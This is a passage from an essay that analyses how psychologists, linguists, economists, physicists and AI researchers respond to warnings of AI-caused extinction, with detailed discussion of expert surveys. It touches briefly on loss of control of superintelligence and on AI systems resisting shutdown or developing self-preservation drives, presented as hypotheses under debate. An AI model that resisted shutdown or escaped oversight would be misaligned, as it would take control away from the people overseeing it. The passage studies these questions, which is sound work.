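The essay also criticizes numerical estimates of the risk. Alexander has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three. Pinker calls such figures "moods with decimal points" (quoted in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, Robbins, 2026). He had argued more soberly in 2018 that nobody can rerun history thousands of times and count the outcomes, so a stated probability for a unique event mostly reflects how confident somebody feels. *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up* (Shermer, 2026), an episode of Michael Shermer's podcast later that week, also covered where the estimates come from.

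This objection does not depend on any forecast about AI, but it applies equally to Pinker's judgement that the scenarios are preposterous, which also expresses a feeling of confidence, though not as a number. Somebody still has to decide how much to spend on preventing a disaster that has never happened, and that decision implies a probability even if nobody writes one down.

Robbins, who wrote her satire in the voice of the novelist Ayn Rand, complains of "more evasion than quarrel". Both men think AI is dangerous and want governments to regulate it. She has a point, though the men still have a major disagreement about whether the danger includes extinction.

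### A computer scientist who doubts both sides

Scott Aaronson disagreed with Pinker about GPT-3 but was less alarmed than Alexander. In his 2023 blog post *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, he put the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction at about 2 per cent. He thought the race was about as likely, or perhaps more likely, to play a central part in saving humanity.

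Aaronson's main objection is to the orthogonality thesis. He accepts that a superintelligence could care only about paperclips, but he thinks it would be hard to combine such intelligence with such a goal, and jokes that he believes only in the "Pretty Large Angle Thesis". If knowledge tends to improve people's goals as well as their abilities, a machine that had mastered moral philosophy might begin to question its own goals. He calls the Second World War a gigantic test of this idea, because the more moral side attracted more of the best scientists and won partly for that reason.

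This is a better response to the thesis than treating it as a prediction, but the historical evidence for it is weak, since it comes from a single war whose winning side included Stalin's Soviet Union. Education may also improve people by building on sympathy they already have for others, which a machine might lack. Aaronson expects that reply and points to ChatGPT, which doesn't seem to pursue one goal single-mindedly. He suggests that future systems might have several goals, or goals that can change.

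Aaronson gives another reason, which he calls emotional. Bullies made his childhood miserable, and to him, being told to fear something merely because it is much cleverer sounds like a bully's attitude towards a nerd. He knows that this doesn't settle the factual question. His answer draws little on his own specialities, complexity theory and quantum computing. His example suggests that looking only at a critic's discipline could miss the most important influence on their opinion.

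Aaronson thinks some of his colleagues were slow to take AI seriously because decades of broken promises about it may have conditioned them to laugh at "Silicon Valley nerds with their febrile Skynet fantasies". He recognises the habit from his own years of explaining that headlines about quantum computers are exaggerated. On this account, the critics are reacting more to a history of hype, which people in many fields have seen, than to their own theories.

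### Language, thought and robots

Gary Marcus had argued since long before GPT-3 that neural networks lacked the ability to handle rules and symbols, which human thought depends on. In his view, this ability lets people apply "one more than two" to trophies, cows or anything else, whereas a network only learns patterns from examples. He wrote in a March 2022 article that deep learning, the method behind modern AI, was "hitting a wall".

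Later models could do simple sums and much harder problems, so the failures Marcus had used as evidence mostly disappeared. Despite his low opinion of the technology, he didn't dismiss concern about it, and in 2023 he signed the open letter that called for a six-month pause. He argued that an unreliable system can do a lot of damage if millions of people depend on it, even if it isn't superintelligent. In September 2026 he rejected the idea that AI would cause human extinction by 2030. These positions are compatible because he thinks the risk comes from AI being worse than its makers believe. Alexander's concern is that AI is getting better.

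Emily Bender's objection comes from linguistics. In a 2020 paper, she and the computational linguist Alexander Koller distinguished the form of language, such as marks on a page, from its meaning, which they defined as the relation between form and what a speaker intends to communicate. They argued that a system trained only on form has no way to learn meaning.

Bender and Koller explained this with a story about an octopus. Two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns which replies usually follow which messages, and eventually cuts the cable and impersonates one of the two people. It manages small talk well enough. Then the other person reports that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. Bender and Koller said the octopus couldn't help, because it has never seen a stick or a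 bear.

Later language models readily give sensible advice about bears and sticks, so the octopus story no longer holds if it was a prediction about what such models can do. If it was a point about the word "meaning", good advice doesn't refute it, because Bender can still say that the model produces useful text and the reader supplies the meaning. Developers now also train models on images and people's feedback, which gives them more to learn from than the octopus, which had only the messages in the cable.

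However, Bender and Koller's argument about the word "meaning" has little to do with the warnings. A program can break into a computer whether or not it means anything by the commands it sends. To turn the argument into an objection to superintelligence, someone has to add that a system without meaning will fail at certain tasks. The objection is then a prediction again, and whoever makes it has to list tasks that current systems can't do.

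A linguist's theory of meaning doesn't determine their view of extinction risk. The linguist Chris Manning, who described the quiet majority that Ng cited, disagrees with Bender and thinks a model can learn a good deal of meaning from the connections between words and other things. Yet he also rejects the fears of extinction.

Rodney Brooks, a longtime roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, is sceptical because he has seen how slowly machines come into use in the physical world. In a 2017 essay on common mistakes in predictions about AI, he discussed a claim that robots would cut the number of American grounds and maintenance workers from a million to 50,000 within 10 to 20 years. Brooks pointed out that no robots were doing such work at the time.

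He also warned against confusing performance with competence. When a person correctly says that a photograph shows people playing frisbee, listeners assume the person knows what a frisbee is and roughly how far one can fly. A program can label the photograph correctly without any of that knowledge. He objected to what he called Hollywood scenarios, in which a superintelligence arrives in a world otherwise like today's. He argued that before anyone builds a very dangerous machine, people will have lived with somewhat dangerous ones and adapted.

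Brooks wrote in 2014 that it was a mistake to worry about malevolent AI in the next few hundred years. That forecast hasn't failed yet, but it relied on a low estimate of what machines could learn, and progress in language models has made it much less secure. His argument about deployment, that robots still have to be manufactured, sold and repaired, doesn't depend on that forecast. But a dangerous machine may not need robots, and new software can reach millions of people within weeks.

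His point about adaptation is harder to judge. The incidents of 2026 warned people before anything worse happened, as he expected, but what Pinker now says about the companies raises doubts about whether people have adapted enough.

The table's prediction column lists claims that later systems have contradicted or weakened. The last column lists arguments that would stand even if AI improved much further.

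| Critic | Prediction about AI's abilities | What happened | Argument that doesn't depend on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinker | Larger models would keep making the simple mistakes of 2022 | Later models stopped making them | Knowledge of the world still takes observation and experiment |
| Marcus | Deep learning was close to its limits | It went on to much harder problems | Unreliable systems are dangerous if people rely on them |
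| Bender | A system trained on text alone can't help with an unfamiliar emergency | Language models give usable advice | Producing the right words isn't the same as meaning them |
| Brooks | Malevolent AI is hundreds of years away | Still open, but much less secure | Machines take a long time to spread through the physical world |

Zador and LeCun aren't in the table because their claim is about what machines will want rather than what they can do. A more capable machine wouldn't by itself prove them wrong, but a machine that resisted shutdown without being trained to would be strong evidence against them.

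### Prices, growth and wealth

Economists often trust what people do with their money more than what they say. Tyler Cowen has applied this idea to warnings about superintelligence, arguing that people who expect doom should buy put options, contracts that pay out if share prices fall. If they don't, perhaps they don't believe what they say. And if the danger were real and well understood, professional investors would presumably have noticed.

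The bet has practical problems. An investor killed in the catastrophe gets nothing from the options, so they make money only if other people become frightened while there is still time to collect. Someone who expects AI to make companies richer every year until a sudden catastrophe would also expect to lose money on the options every year.

The podcaster Liron Shapira, who takes the warnings seriously, has a more interesting answer. American shares cost about 20 times the profits that investors expect over the next year. Shapira, in *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*, says that someone who expects doom can arrive at the same price. A standard formula shows how. If companies pay out all their profits, the price of a share divided by next year's profit is

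1 ÷ (required return + yearly chance of doom − yearly growth)

As an illustration, suppose investors require a return of 8 per cent and expect growth of 3 per cent with no chance of doom. The required return, minus growth, plus the annual chance of doom, is 5 per cent, so the price is 20 times profits. If investors instead expect a 5 per cent chance of doom each year but also expect AI to raise growth to 8 per cent, the sum is still 5 per cent and the price is the same. Share prices alone therefore can't show whether investors expect an ordinary future or one that brings either riches or extinction.

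Shapira concedes that Cowen has a stronger case with interest rates, where this problem doesn't arise. People who expect to die soon or to become much richer both have little reason to save, so the two beliefs should push interest rates up instead of cancelling out.

The effect on interest rates depends on how likely and how soon a warning says extinction is. Evan Hubinger's estimate of at least a 10 per cent chance within ten years is roughly 1 per cent a year, which in a simple model would add about one percentage point to rates. Inflation, government borrowing and other factors move rates by more than that, so the effect would be hard to see. A 50 per cent chance within ten years would add almost seven points, which would be hard to miss. Low rates would therefore be good evidence that investors don't think extinction is likely soon, but much weaker evidence that they reject a 10 per cent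 risk. In either case, rates reflect what investors believe, and investors can be wrong.

Economics doesn't have to lead to dismissal. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, modelled the trade-off between AI's benefits and its dangers in a 2023 paper, "The A.I. Dilemma". In a simple version, AI raises everyone's consumption by 10 per cent a year but carries a 1 per cent chance each year of killing everybody. People can stop using it whenever they like and keep what they have gained, and the question is how long they should continue.

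Jones measures the value of a year of life as a multiple of what a person consumes in a year, and begins with a multiple of about 6. Another year of AI gives people an extra 10 per cent of a year's consumption but exposes them to a 1 per cent chance of death. The gain outweighs the risk as long as the multiple is below 10, because 1 per cent of 10 years' consumption is 10 per cent of one year's. As people get richer, extra goods matter less to them and staying alive matters more, so the multiple rises until it reaches 10 and it is time to stop.

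The result depends heavily on how quickly extra goods lose their value. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing, a common assumption, people should continue for 40 years, accepting a one in three chance of extinction in total. If extra goods lose their value somewhat faster, people should stop after four or five years, at a total risk of about 4 per cent. Jones had to assume the 1 per cent annual risk, so his model doesn't test whether the warnings are true. But it shows how two economists who accept that the warnings could be true might agree on every fact about AI and still disagree over whether to build it, because they value extra consumption differently.

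Kaushik Basu, a former chief economist of the World Bank, responded to the warnings of September 2026 in *Is an AI-pocalypse inevitable?* He argues that societies can avoid an AI apocalypse if they curb big technology companies' concentrations of wealth, which translates a claim about machines into a question about who owns them. Cowen, Jones and Basu are all economists, but each has translated the warning into something different.

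### Why several physicists joined the warners

The physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark, Frank Wilczek and Martin Rees all took the danger of superintelligence seriously. One reason may be that physicists think of a brain as matter like any other, as Hawking and his co-authors did when they wrote about arranging particles. Tegmark developed this point in his 2017 book *Life 3.0*, arguing that a computation depends on the pattern and not on the material that carries it out.

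Physicists also have a history of building things that might kill everyone. In 2003, long before AI was a popular worry, Rees published *Our Final Hour*, which considered about a dozen ways the world might end. Pinker recounts in his 2018 essay that these included a particle collider accident that creates a black hole or turns all matter into something else. He presents the book as an example of scientists using their ingenuity to invent new catastrophes. It could equally show that physicists feel responsible for the risks of their work, since they run the colliders.

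In 2025 Tegmark put the warning in terms borrowed from physics, urging AI companies to calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that people will lose control of a superintelligence. He named it after Arthur Compton, one of the physicists who considered whether the first atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Tegmark's own estimate was about 90 per cent. The name makes this number sound better established than it is, because Compton's colleagues could use measurements of real nuclear reactions, while Tegmark's calculation relied on how well weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones in games.

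The Oxford physicist David Deutsch accepts that machines could think, but argues that they couldn't have thoughts that are forever beyond people. In his view, human minds can in principle understand any explanation, much as a universal computer can run any program, though a machine might be faster or have more memory. Deutsch expects a true artificial general intelligence to be a person, and objects to plans to shackle it as one would to enslaving anyone else.

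That is a serious argument against picturing people as ants beside a superintelligence, but speed alone might give the machine a decisive advantage. A machine that thought a thousand times faster than a person would do nearly three years of human thinking in a day, and a general who needed three years to understand each of the enemy's moves would lose.

Of the four physicists who took the warnings seriously, Hawking, Tegmark and Wilczek signed the same newspaper article, and Rees and Hawking were colleagues at Cambridge. Their views aren't independent, so their agreement doesn't show what most physicists think.

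### The warnings as a social event

Researchers who study technology and society often begin by asking who is speaking and why people listen. Emily Bender, though a linguist, did the same in September 2026. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* quotes her complaint about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". The magazine's writer agrees that journalists treat people in the industry with awe and put their critics in a "sceptics box". On this view, as for Galanos, the important facts about the warnings concern the news and the industry. Such research can show that the public hears a biased sample of opinion, but not what a fair sample would conclude about the machines.

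The two writers in Breakthrough Journal are unusually open about judging AI by what they know from other fields. They say they have no special knowledge of AI, but have spent much of their careers separating real environmental dangers from apocalyptic claims about technology. That work taught them that new risks usually resemble old ones more than people admit. They want anyone predicting a catastrophe to explain how it would happen.

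Their method doesn't lead them to dismiss everything. They doubt that AI systems act on their own motives, but they take the Hugging Face incident seriously and point out that software can do terrible damage without being self-aware or autonomous. The risk in their approach is that people who have spent decades among exaggerated claims may expect the next one to be exaggerated too. Pinker's 2018 essay mentions the hole in the ozone layer as a global problem that people dealt with, which they did because scientists' warnings were right.

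*Consciousness Still Matters*, an essay in the online philosophical magazine The Hinternet, turns the warning into a question about minds. Yudkowsky and Soares write that whether Stockfish, a program that plays chess far better than any person, really "wants" to win is "between you and your dictionary". The essayist objects that the question matters for prediction, and that much of Yudkowsky and Soares's case makes sense only if the machines will become conscious.

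Yudkowsky and Soares seem to be right, at least about chess. Anyone who predicts that Stockfish will defend its king will usually be correct, whether or not they think it is conscious. To counter this, the essayist would have to name something that a conscious machine would do and an unconscious one wouldn't. Consciousness might matter in situations less orderly than a chess game, but showing that would take an argument about behaviour, not just a philosopher's interest in the question.

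### Whether a person's field predicts the response

The cases so far fit the idea of translation well, but the way they were chosen makes that likely. Anybody looking for a psychologist's objection will pick a psychologist who used psychology, and critics who ignored their own discipline tend to get left out. Aaronson is included because he argued with Pinker, and his answer had more to do with bullies than with computer science.

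People with the same training can easily be found on opposite sides. The psychologist who wrote *Race Against the Machine* urged readers to heed the warnings that Pinker calls preposterous. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has a doctorate in neuroscience, like Zador, and signed the 2023 statement on extinction. Brooks and Moravec are both roboticists, but Moravec expected machines to replace humanity and was pleased about it. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared a prize for the same work but disagree about the warnings. AI researchers in general are split too. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a survey of 1,580 of them in which just over half thought there was at least a 10 per cent chance of extinction or something similarly bad.

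The same objection also turns up in several disciplines. The psychologist Pinker, the neuroscientist Zador and the computer scientist LeCun all say that intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate. They may have reached this view separately from what they know about evolution, or the argument may have spread because it is a good one.

A proper test of how disciplines shape responses would use a random sample of people from several fields. Researchers could give everyone the same short argument about superintelligence and ask for a probability and a main objection. Judges could then try to guess each person's field from the anonymized objection. If they did well but the probabilities were similar across fields, that would suggest that training affects people's reasons more than their conclusions. The examples here fit that pattern, but they were hand-picked, so they can't settle the question.

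## How common dismissal is among experts

Some experts dismiss the warnings and others share them, so individual quotations don't show how common dismissal is. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists p(doom) estimates from eleven well-known people, meaning the probability they give that AI will cause extinction or a comparable disaster. Yann LeCun's is below 0.01 per cent and Roman Yampolskiy's is 99.9 per cent. Ten of the eleven give at least 10 per cent, but people often become well known in this debate because they are worried. Surveys are a better guide to how many experts dismiss the warnings, although their results depend heavily on how the questions are worded.

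### The dispute of 2016

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports the results of a questionnaire sent to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. Of 549 people, 170 (31 per cent) answered. The typical respondent saw an even chance of human-level AI by about 2040 to 2050 and expected superintelligence within 30 years of that. On average, respondents put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome for humanity at about one in three.

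Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, doubted that these people represented the field. In 2016 he asked 193 fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence when they thought superintelligence would arrive, and 80 replied (41 per cent). None chose the next 10 years, 7.5 per cent chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5 per cent more than 25 years, and 25 per cent never. *MIT Technology Review* published his article under the headline "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity".

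But Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it was a threat. The political scientist Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell made this point in the same magazine that November, under a headline that began "Yes, We Are Worried". Russell had himself answered "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's poll.

The two surveys barely conflict. Someone who expected human-level AI in 2045 and superintelligence a couple of decades later would have chosen "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's poll. A quarter of the fellows who replied to that poll did dismiss the idea, saying superintelligence would never come. Etzioni also fairly criticized Müller and Bostrom's sample, because two of its four groups had attended conferences on the theory of AI or on human-level AI, and people who dismiss a subject rarely attend conferences about it.

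### The newest surveys

The news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026 how plausible it was that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. According to Playtech's Romanian news report *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 30 per cent called this very plausible, 33 per cent somewhat plausible and 8 per cent not at all plausible. Yet nearly half expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good, while 29 per cent expected it to be bad.

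Playtech reported in its headline that almost 40 per cent of respondents wanted the most advanced AI development slowed down. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported that more than half wanted it slowed or stopped, apparently in the same survey. Both figures can be right if the second also includes people who wanted it stopped. Playtech reports no response rate, and even a random sample of 103 people could be off by up to 10 percentage points.

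For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues consulted 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries between September and November 2025. The specialists answered in three rounds and saw one another's anonymous reasons between rounds. Of the 826 people whose invitations the researchers could track, 20 per cent took part. On average, the specialists estimated a 21.5 per cent chance of a catastrophe from AI with dangerous capabilities within five years if nobody took new precautions.

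"Catastrophe" here included any harm that killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion, so the result is a weaker endorsement of the warnings than it sounds. Saeri and colleagues point out that forecasters in tournaments with a threshold of 800 million deaths gave estimates between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent by 2030. Those were different people, but much of the gap probably comes from the definition. Saeri and colleagues also acknowledge that experts who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their peers.

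People outside computer science are also concerned. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* reports urgent concern about catastrophic risks among 111 national security experts. This may overstate concern among experts generally, because the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the issue, supported the project, and national security work involves thinking about disasters.

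### Thousands of authors and four wordings

None of these surveys asked for the probability of human extinction. The survey people still quote for that is from October 2023. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues contacted researchers who had published in six leading AI venues. AI Impacts, the research group behind the survey, counted 2,778 responses from 18,459 working email addresses, or 15 per cent. In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* still used the survey as its benchmark when it put the same question to 241 language models. The models learned from text that people wrote, so their answers don't count as extra expert opinions.

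Grace and colleagues asked nearly everyone about "extremely bad" outcomes and then gave each person one of three more direct questions, chosen at random.

| What the question asked about | Answers | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run effects, such as extinction, assuming machines that beat people at every task | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| AI causing extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
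| The same outcome within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| The same outcome because people can't control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |

Respondents asked about extinction through loss of control of AI gave a median probability of 10 per cent, while those asked about extinction from AI by any route gave 5 per cent. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so its probability can't be the higher of the two. Naming a cause may have made the disaster easier to imagine. The difference between 5 and 10 per cent therefore deserves little weight, though under every wording a large minority gave at least 10 per cent.

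Gizmodo simplified the survey's findings further, reporting that leading scientists saw a 5 per cent chance that AI would "become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity". The median answer to the question about control was 10 per cent, and all three direct questions also covered disasters that people survive. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey says that literal extinction may account for only a small part of the probability that researchers gave.

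The mean can make the same answers sound much more alarming than the median does. For the question about extinction or disempowerment by any route, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* gives a mean of 16.2 per cent, over three times the median. If ten researchers answered 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 5, 10, 20, 35 and 80 per cent, the median would be 5 per cent, because the two middle answers are both 5, and the mean would be 16.3 per cent. If the most worried researcher said 20 instead of 80, the mean would fall to 10.3 per cent and the median would stay the same.

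A few very high answers can raise the mean a long way, and nobody can offset them by answering less than zero. The median better describes a typical researcher, while the mean gives equal weight to every opinion, including the most worried. A sceptic who quotes the median of 5 per cent and someone who quotes the mean of 16 per cent as a warning are both reporting the survey correctly.

Neither figure measures how many researchers dismiss the risk. In this sample, 42 per cent gave extremely bad outcomes less than a 5 per cent chance. The share who dismiss the risk must be lower, because somebody who answers 3 per cent has hardly dismissed the possibility of human extinction.

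Sixty-eight per cent of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but almost half of those optimists gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 per cent chance. Seventy per cent wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, up from 49 per cent in 2016. Yet 55 per cent of those asked said that people's concerns about future risks from AI were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. Many researchers apparently think that other people worry for the wrong reasons, but that the problem still deserves more work.

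Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, respondents came to expect powerful AI sooner but didn't become more frightened. The date by which they saw an even chance of machines beating people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, while the mean probability they gave to an extremely bad outcome fell from 14 to 9 per cent.

Other groups have given lower figures. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 tournament that asked for the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100. The median was 3 per cent among AI experts, 2 per cent among experts on nuclear and biological risks, and 0.38 per cent among "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. They also cite a 2022 survey of computational linguistics researchers, in which 36 per cent agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as an all-out nuclear war, and 64 per cent disagreed. Only about 5 per cent of the linguistics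 researchers took part.

### What worries researchers most

In June and July 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked researchers who had published AI papers to write down the "one thing" that most worried them about AI, without asking for probabilities (*What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026). Only 3 per cent named existential risk. Malicious use came top with 11 per cent, followed by misuse, misinformation and lost jobs. A further 4 per cent of answers were about keeping AI under control and in line with human values. When asked to weigh AI's benefits against its risks, 87 per cent said the benefits equalled or outweighed the risks.

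O'Donovan and colleagues sent 99,516 invitations and analysed 4,260 responses. They report a response rate of 7.6 per cent, which counts everyone who started the survey. AI Impacts calculates 4 per cent, which matches the number of responses analysed.

*Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, an article by Karanam, a member of the survey team, answers its title with "Our survey suggests not". This repeats Etzioni's mistake, because the survey asked what worried researchers most, not whether they were concerned about the existential threat at all. Someone could put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent and still name misinformation as their main worry, since it is already happening. Researchers in Grace and colleagues' survey had similar priorities. 86 per cent said the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, the highest share for any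 of the eleven scenarios they were given.

Even so, the 3 per cent figure is the finding that most helps the sceptics. O'Donovan and colleagues argue that asking researchers for a probability of extinction determines in advance what they will think about. When they let researchers choose the subject, few chose extinction. This is good evidence that the public debate is out of proportion to what researchers care about, as critics say, but it doesn't show how many researchers think the warnings are false.

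### Whether sceptics know the arguments

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine learning papers, and 111 (10 per cent) responded. They rated how well they knew various technical terms and how far they agreed with nine statements about AI.

The experts' answers fell into two patterns. Some saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to say that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always turn them off, and that the catastrophic risks were overstated. Others saw it as an uncontrollable agent, expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves, and wanted more caution. The patterns overlap a good deal, though. Seventy-seven per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent agreed that such risks are generally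 overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

Many respondents didn't know the vocabulary of AI safety. Sixty-three per cent had never heard of instrumental convergence or had heard only the name. (Field writes in the abstract that just 21 per cent had heard of it, but the results show that 21 per cent knew it well or fairly well.) People who knew the term were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in that opinion. The difference was larger on whether people can always turn off a misbehaving AI. Among respondents who knew about "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, only 15 per cent agreed that they can, against 41 per cent of the rest.

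Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement. But the causation could run the other way, because people who worry about the subject often go on to study it. About 9 per cent of the sample were professional safety researchers, and even a group that small could produce much of such a weak correlation.

Field also ran an experiment that tests the explanation more directly. Participants read one of four passages, such as Russell's summary of the problem or, for comparison, a news article that didn't mention existential risk. Their opinions moved slightly towards concern, but the change wasn't statistically significant. Only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 for each passage, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Reading a short extract may also change opinions less than months of study would.

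In the larger 2023 survey, AI Impacts looked separately at respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of machines smarter than people. Their median estimate for extinction or disempowerment was 5 per cent, the same as everyone else's. If ignorance of the arguments were the main source of low concern, these people should have given lower answers. Those who had thought about the subject a lot did give somewhat higher answers, so familiarity may raise concern a little, or concern may lead people to think about the subject more.

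### What researchers say when they hear the argument

In March 2022 the researcher Vael Gates interviewed around 100 AI experts, presented the standard arguments for existential risk and asked what they thought. Field later used the language model Claude to identify the main objections in 42 of the transcripts, and based the survey's nine statements on them. The survey therefore gives a rough idea of how many experts share each objection.

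| Objection | Share of Field's respondents who agreed |
|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% |
| Human-level AI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 37% |
| People can always turn off an AI that behaves badly | 35% |
| Safety work often slows important progress and wastes time | 17% |

Of the five objections, the two about goals and the off switch deny a premise of the core argument, two others are about priorities, and none is ridicule. Researchers may be more polite to an interviewer than to a journalist or a rival, but the interviews suggest that many people who dismiss the warnings in a sentence could give a reason if asked. None of the objections persuaded a majority of Field's small sample.

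Gates also found that machine learning researchers preferred technical material by others in their field to philosophical writing. Some may therefore have been reacting to the style in which they first encountered the argument.

### Who answers surveys

People who care about a subject are more likely to answer questions about it, and the effect can be large. The audience at the Harvard event on existential risk gave a mean probability of 50.5 per cent before the event, about three times the mean among AI researchers. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a forecasting survey with self-selected participants, three-quarters of whom gave more than a 10 per cent chance of extremely bad outcomes.

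Critics suspect that Grace and colleagues' survey has the same problem. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes several of them, including the AI ethics researcher Margaret Mitchell, who had ignored the invitation to take part. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also fund work on existential risk, paid for the survey.

AI Impacts has good answers to much of the concern about who responded to its survey. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and respondents were paid. Of those who started, 95 per cent reached the end, so few people can have quit over the questions about extinction. Only 10 per cent described the social impact of smarter-than-human machines as a particular interest. But AI Impacts can't rule out that people who find all speculation about AI's future silly deleted the email. In 2024 it asked people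 who had declined to take part for their reasons. Twelve gave them, and two of those said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research.

Even a perfect sample would show only what researchers believe, and their forecasts have been poor in at least one area, mathematics. In 2023 they expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could produce publishable theorems or solve a long-standing mathematical problem. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a 2025 survey in which a quarter of experts gave AI only a 30 per cent chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous questions in mathematics, by 2040. OpenAI's model solved one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. This weakens any reassurance based on experts thinking superintelligence is far away, but it doesn't show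 whether their estimates of the chance of extinction are too low or too high.

Of the 2,704 researchers who answered the survey's question about extremely bad outcomes, about 1,030 gave them at least a 10 per cent chance. Critics argue that worried researchers were more likely to respond. But even if everyone who ignored the email considered the danger negligible, those 1,030 would still be nearly 6 per cent of everyone the survey reached. They would be a small minority, but far too many for anyone to say that no serious AI researcher is worried.

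## How ridicule affects what people say, and when it loses force

Many AI researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 per cent or more when a survey asks them, but far fewer have said anything like that under their own names. Fear of ridicule may be one reason. The suspected process works like this:

1. A researcher who takes the danger seriously expects colleagues to find it silly, and so says nothing or chooses milder words.
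2. The colleagues look around and see no respected person who is worried.
3. They conclude that only cranks worry about it, and they go on joking.
4. The next researcher with the same worry has even more reason to keep quiet.

Ridicule can keep people quiet about the risks of superintelligence even if most of them are privately worried, because each judges the others' views by what they say. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance.

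Silence can also end abruptly. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed why, using a model in which each person acts once enough others have. In a laboratory of ten researchers, one might speak up regardless, another once one person has, another once two have, and so on up to nine. All ten would end up speaking. But if the researcher who was waiting for one person waited for two instead, only the first would speak. The researchers' opinions would be almost identical in both cases, but the laboratory would look alarmed only in the first. Many people can therefore suddenly voice agreement without any of them having changed their mind.

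The pressure to keep quiet usually seems modest. In 1974 the German pollster Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann proposed that people who think their opinion is unpopular keep it to themselves, which makes it look even less popular. She called this the spiral of silence. Jörg Matthes and two colleagues combined 66 studies of it in 2018 and found a correlation of about 0.1 between thinking that others agree and being willing to speak, which accounts for about 1 per cent of the variation. The pressure may be stronger among colleagues who decide one another's careers, and in the experiments on jeer pressure, watching ridicule made people conform. But for ridicule to silence a whole field, its effect would have to be much larger than this research has found.

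The Center for AI Safety published a statement on extinction risk from AI in May 2023, with a short introduction acknowledging that people could find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks. The statement was meant to create "common knowledge" of how many experts shared that concern. A list of signatures can do this because the names appear together, so nobody has to be the first to speak publicly.

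### Laughter at the White House

Two months before that statement, *Time* magazine published an article by Eliezer Yudkowsky calling for an indefinite halt to training the most powerful AI systems. At a White House press briefing on 30 March 2023, the Fox News reporter Peter Doocy read out the article's prediction that "literally everyone on Earth will die" and asked the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, whether she agreed that this did not sound good. She and others in the room laughed, and she joked about his delivery before turning to the government's existing work on AI.

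When Doocy raised the subject again at the end of May, she answered seriously. She called AI one of the most powerful technologies of the time and said that its risks had to be addressed first.

The two briefings fit the obvious explanation that respected names make a claim harder to laugh at, but they can't separate that effect from other differences between them. By the second briefing, Geoffrey Hinton had left Google and the heads of three leading AI companies had signed the statement, so the worry no longer belonged to one little-known institute. The claim was also milder. Yudkowsky had predicted that everyone would die, while the statement said only that reducing the risk should be a priority. Doocy's deadpan first question had also invited a laugh, and the White House had met the heads of several AI companies in early May, so its staff had prepared answers on the subject.

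Hinton's example may have had a more lasting effect on researchers. Qureshi, introducing an interview with the writer Jasmine Sun, reports that technical work on AI safety now suffers less from low status, partly because pioneers such as Hinton warned about the dangers.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build a superintelligence that could improve itself.

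His most widely repeated statement was that his colleagues building AI "earnestly believe" it might kill everyone before the decade is over. LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* quotes his next claim, that many executives and senior researchers censor themselves. He said they "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", but that he heard the same people express fear in private.
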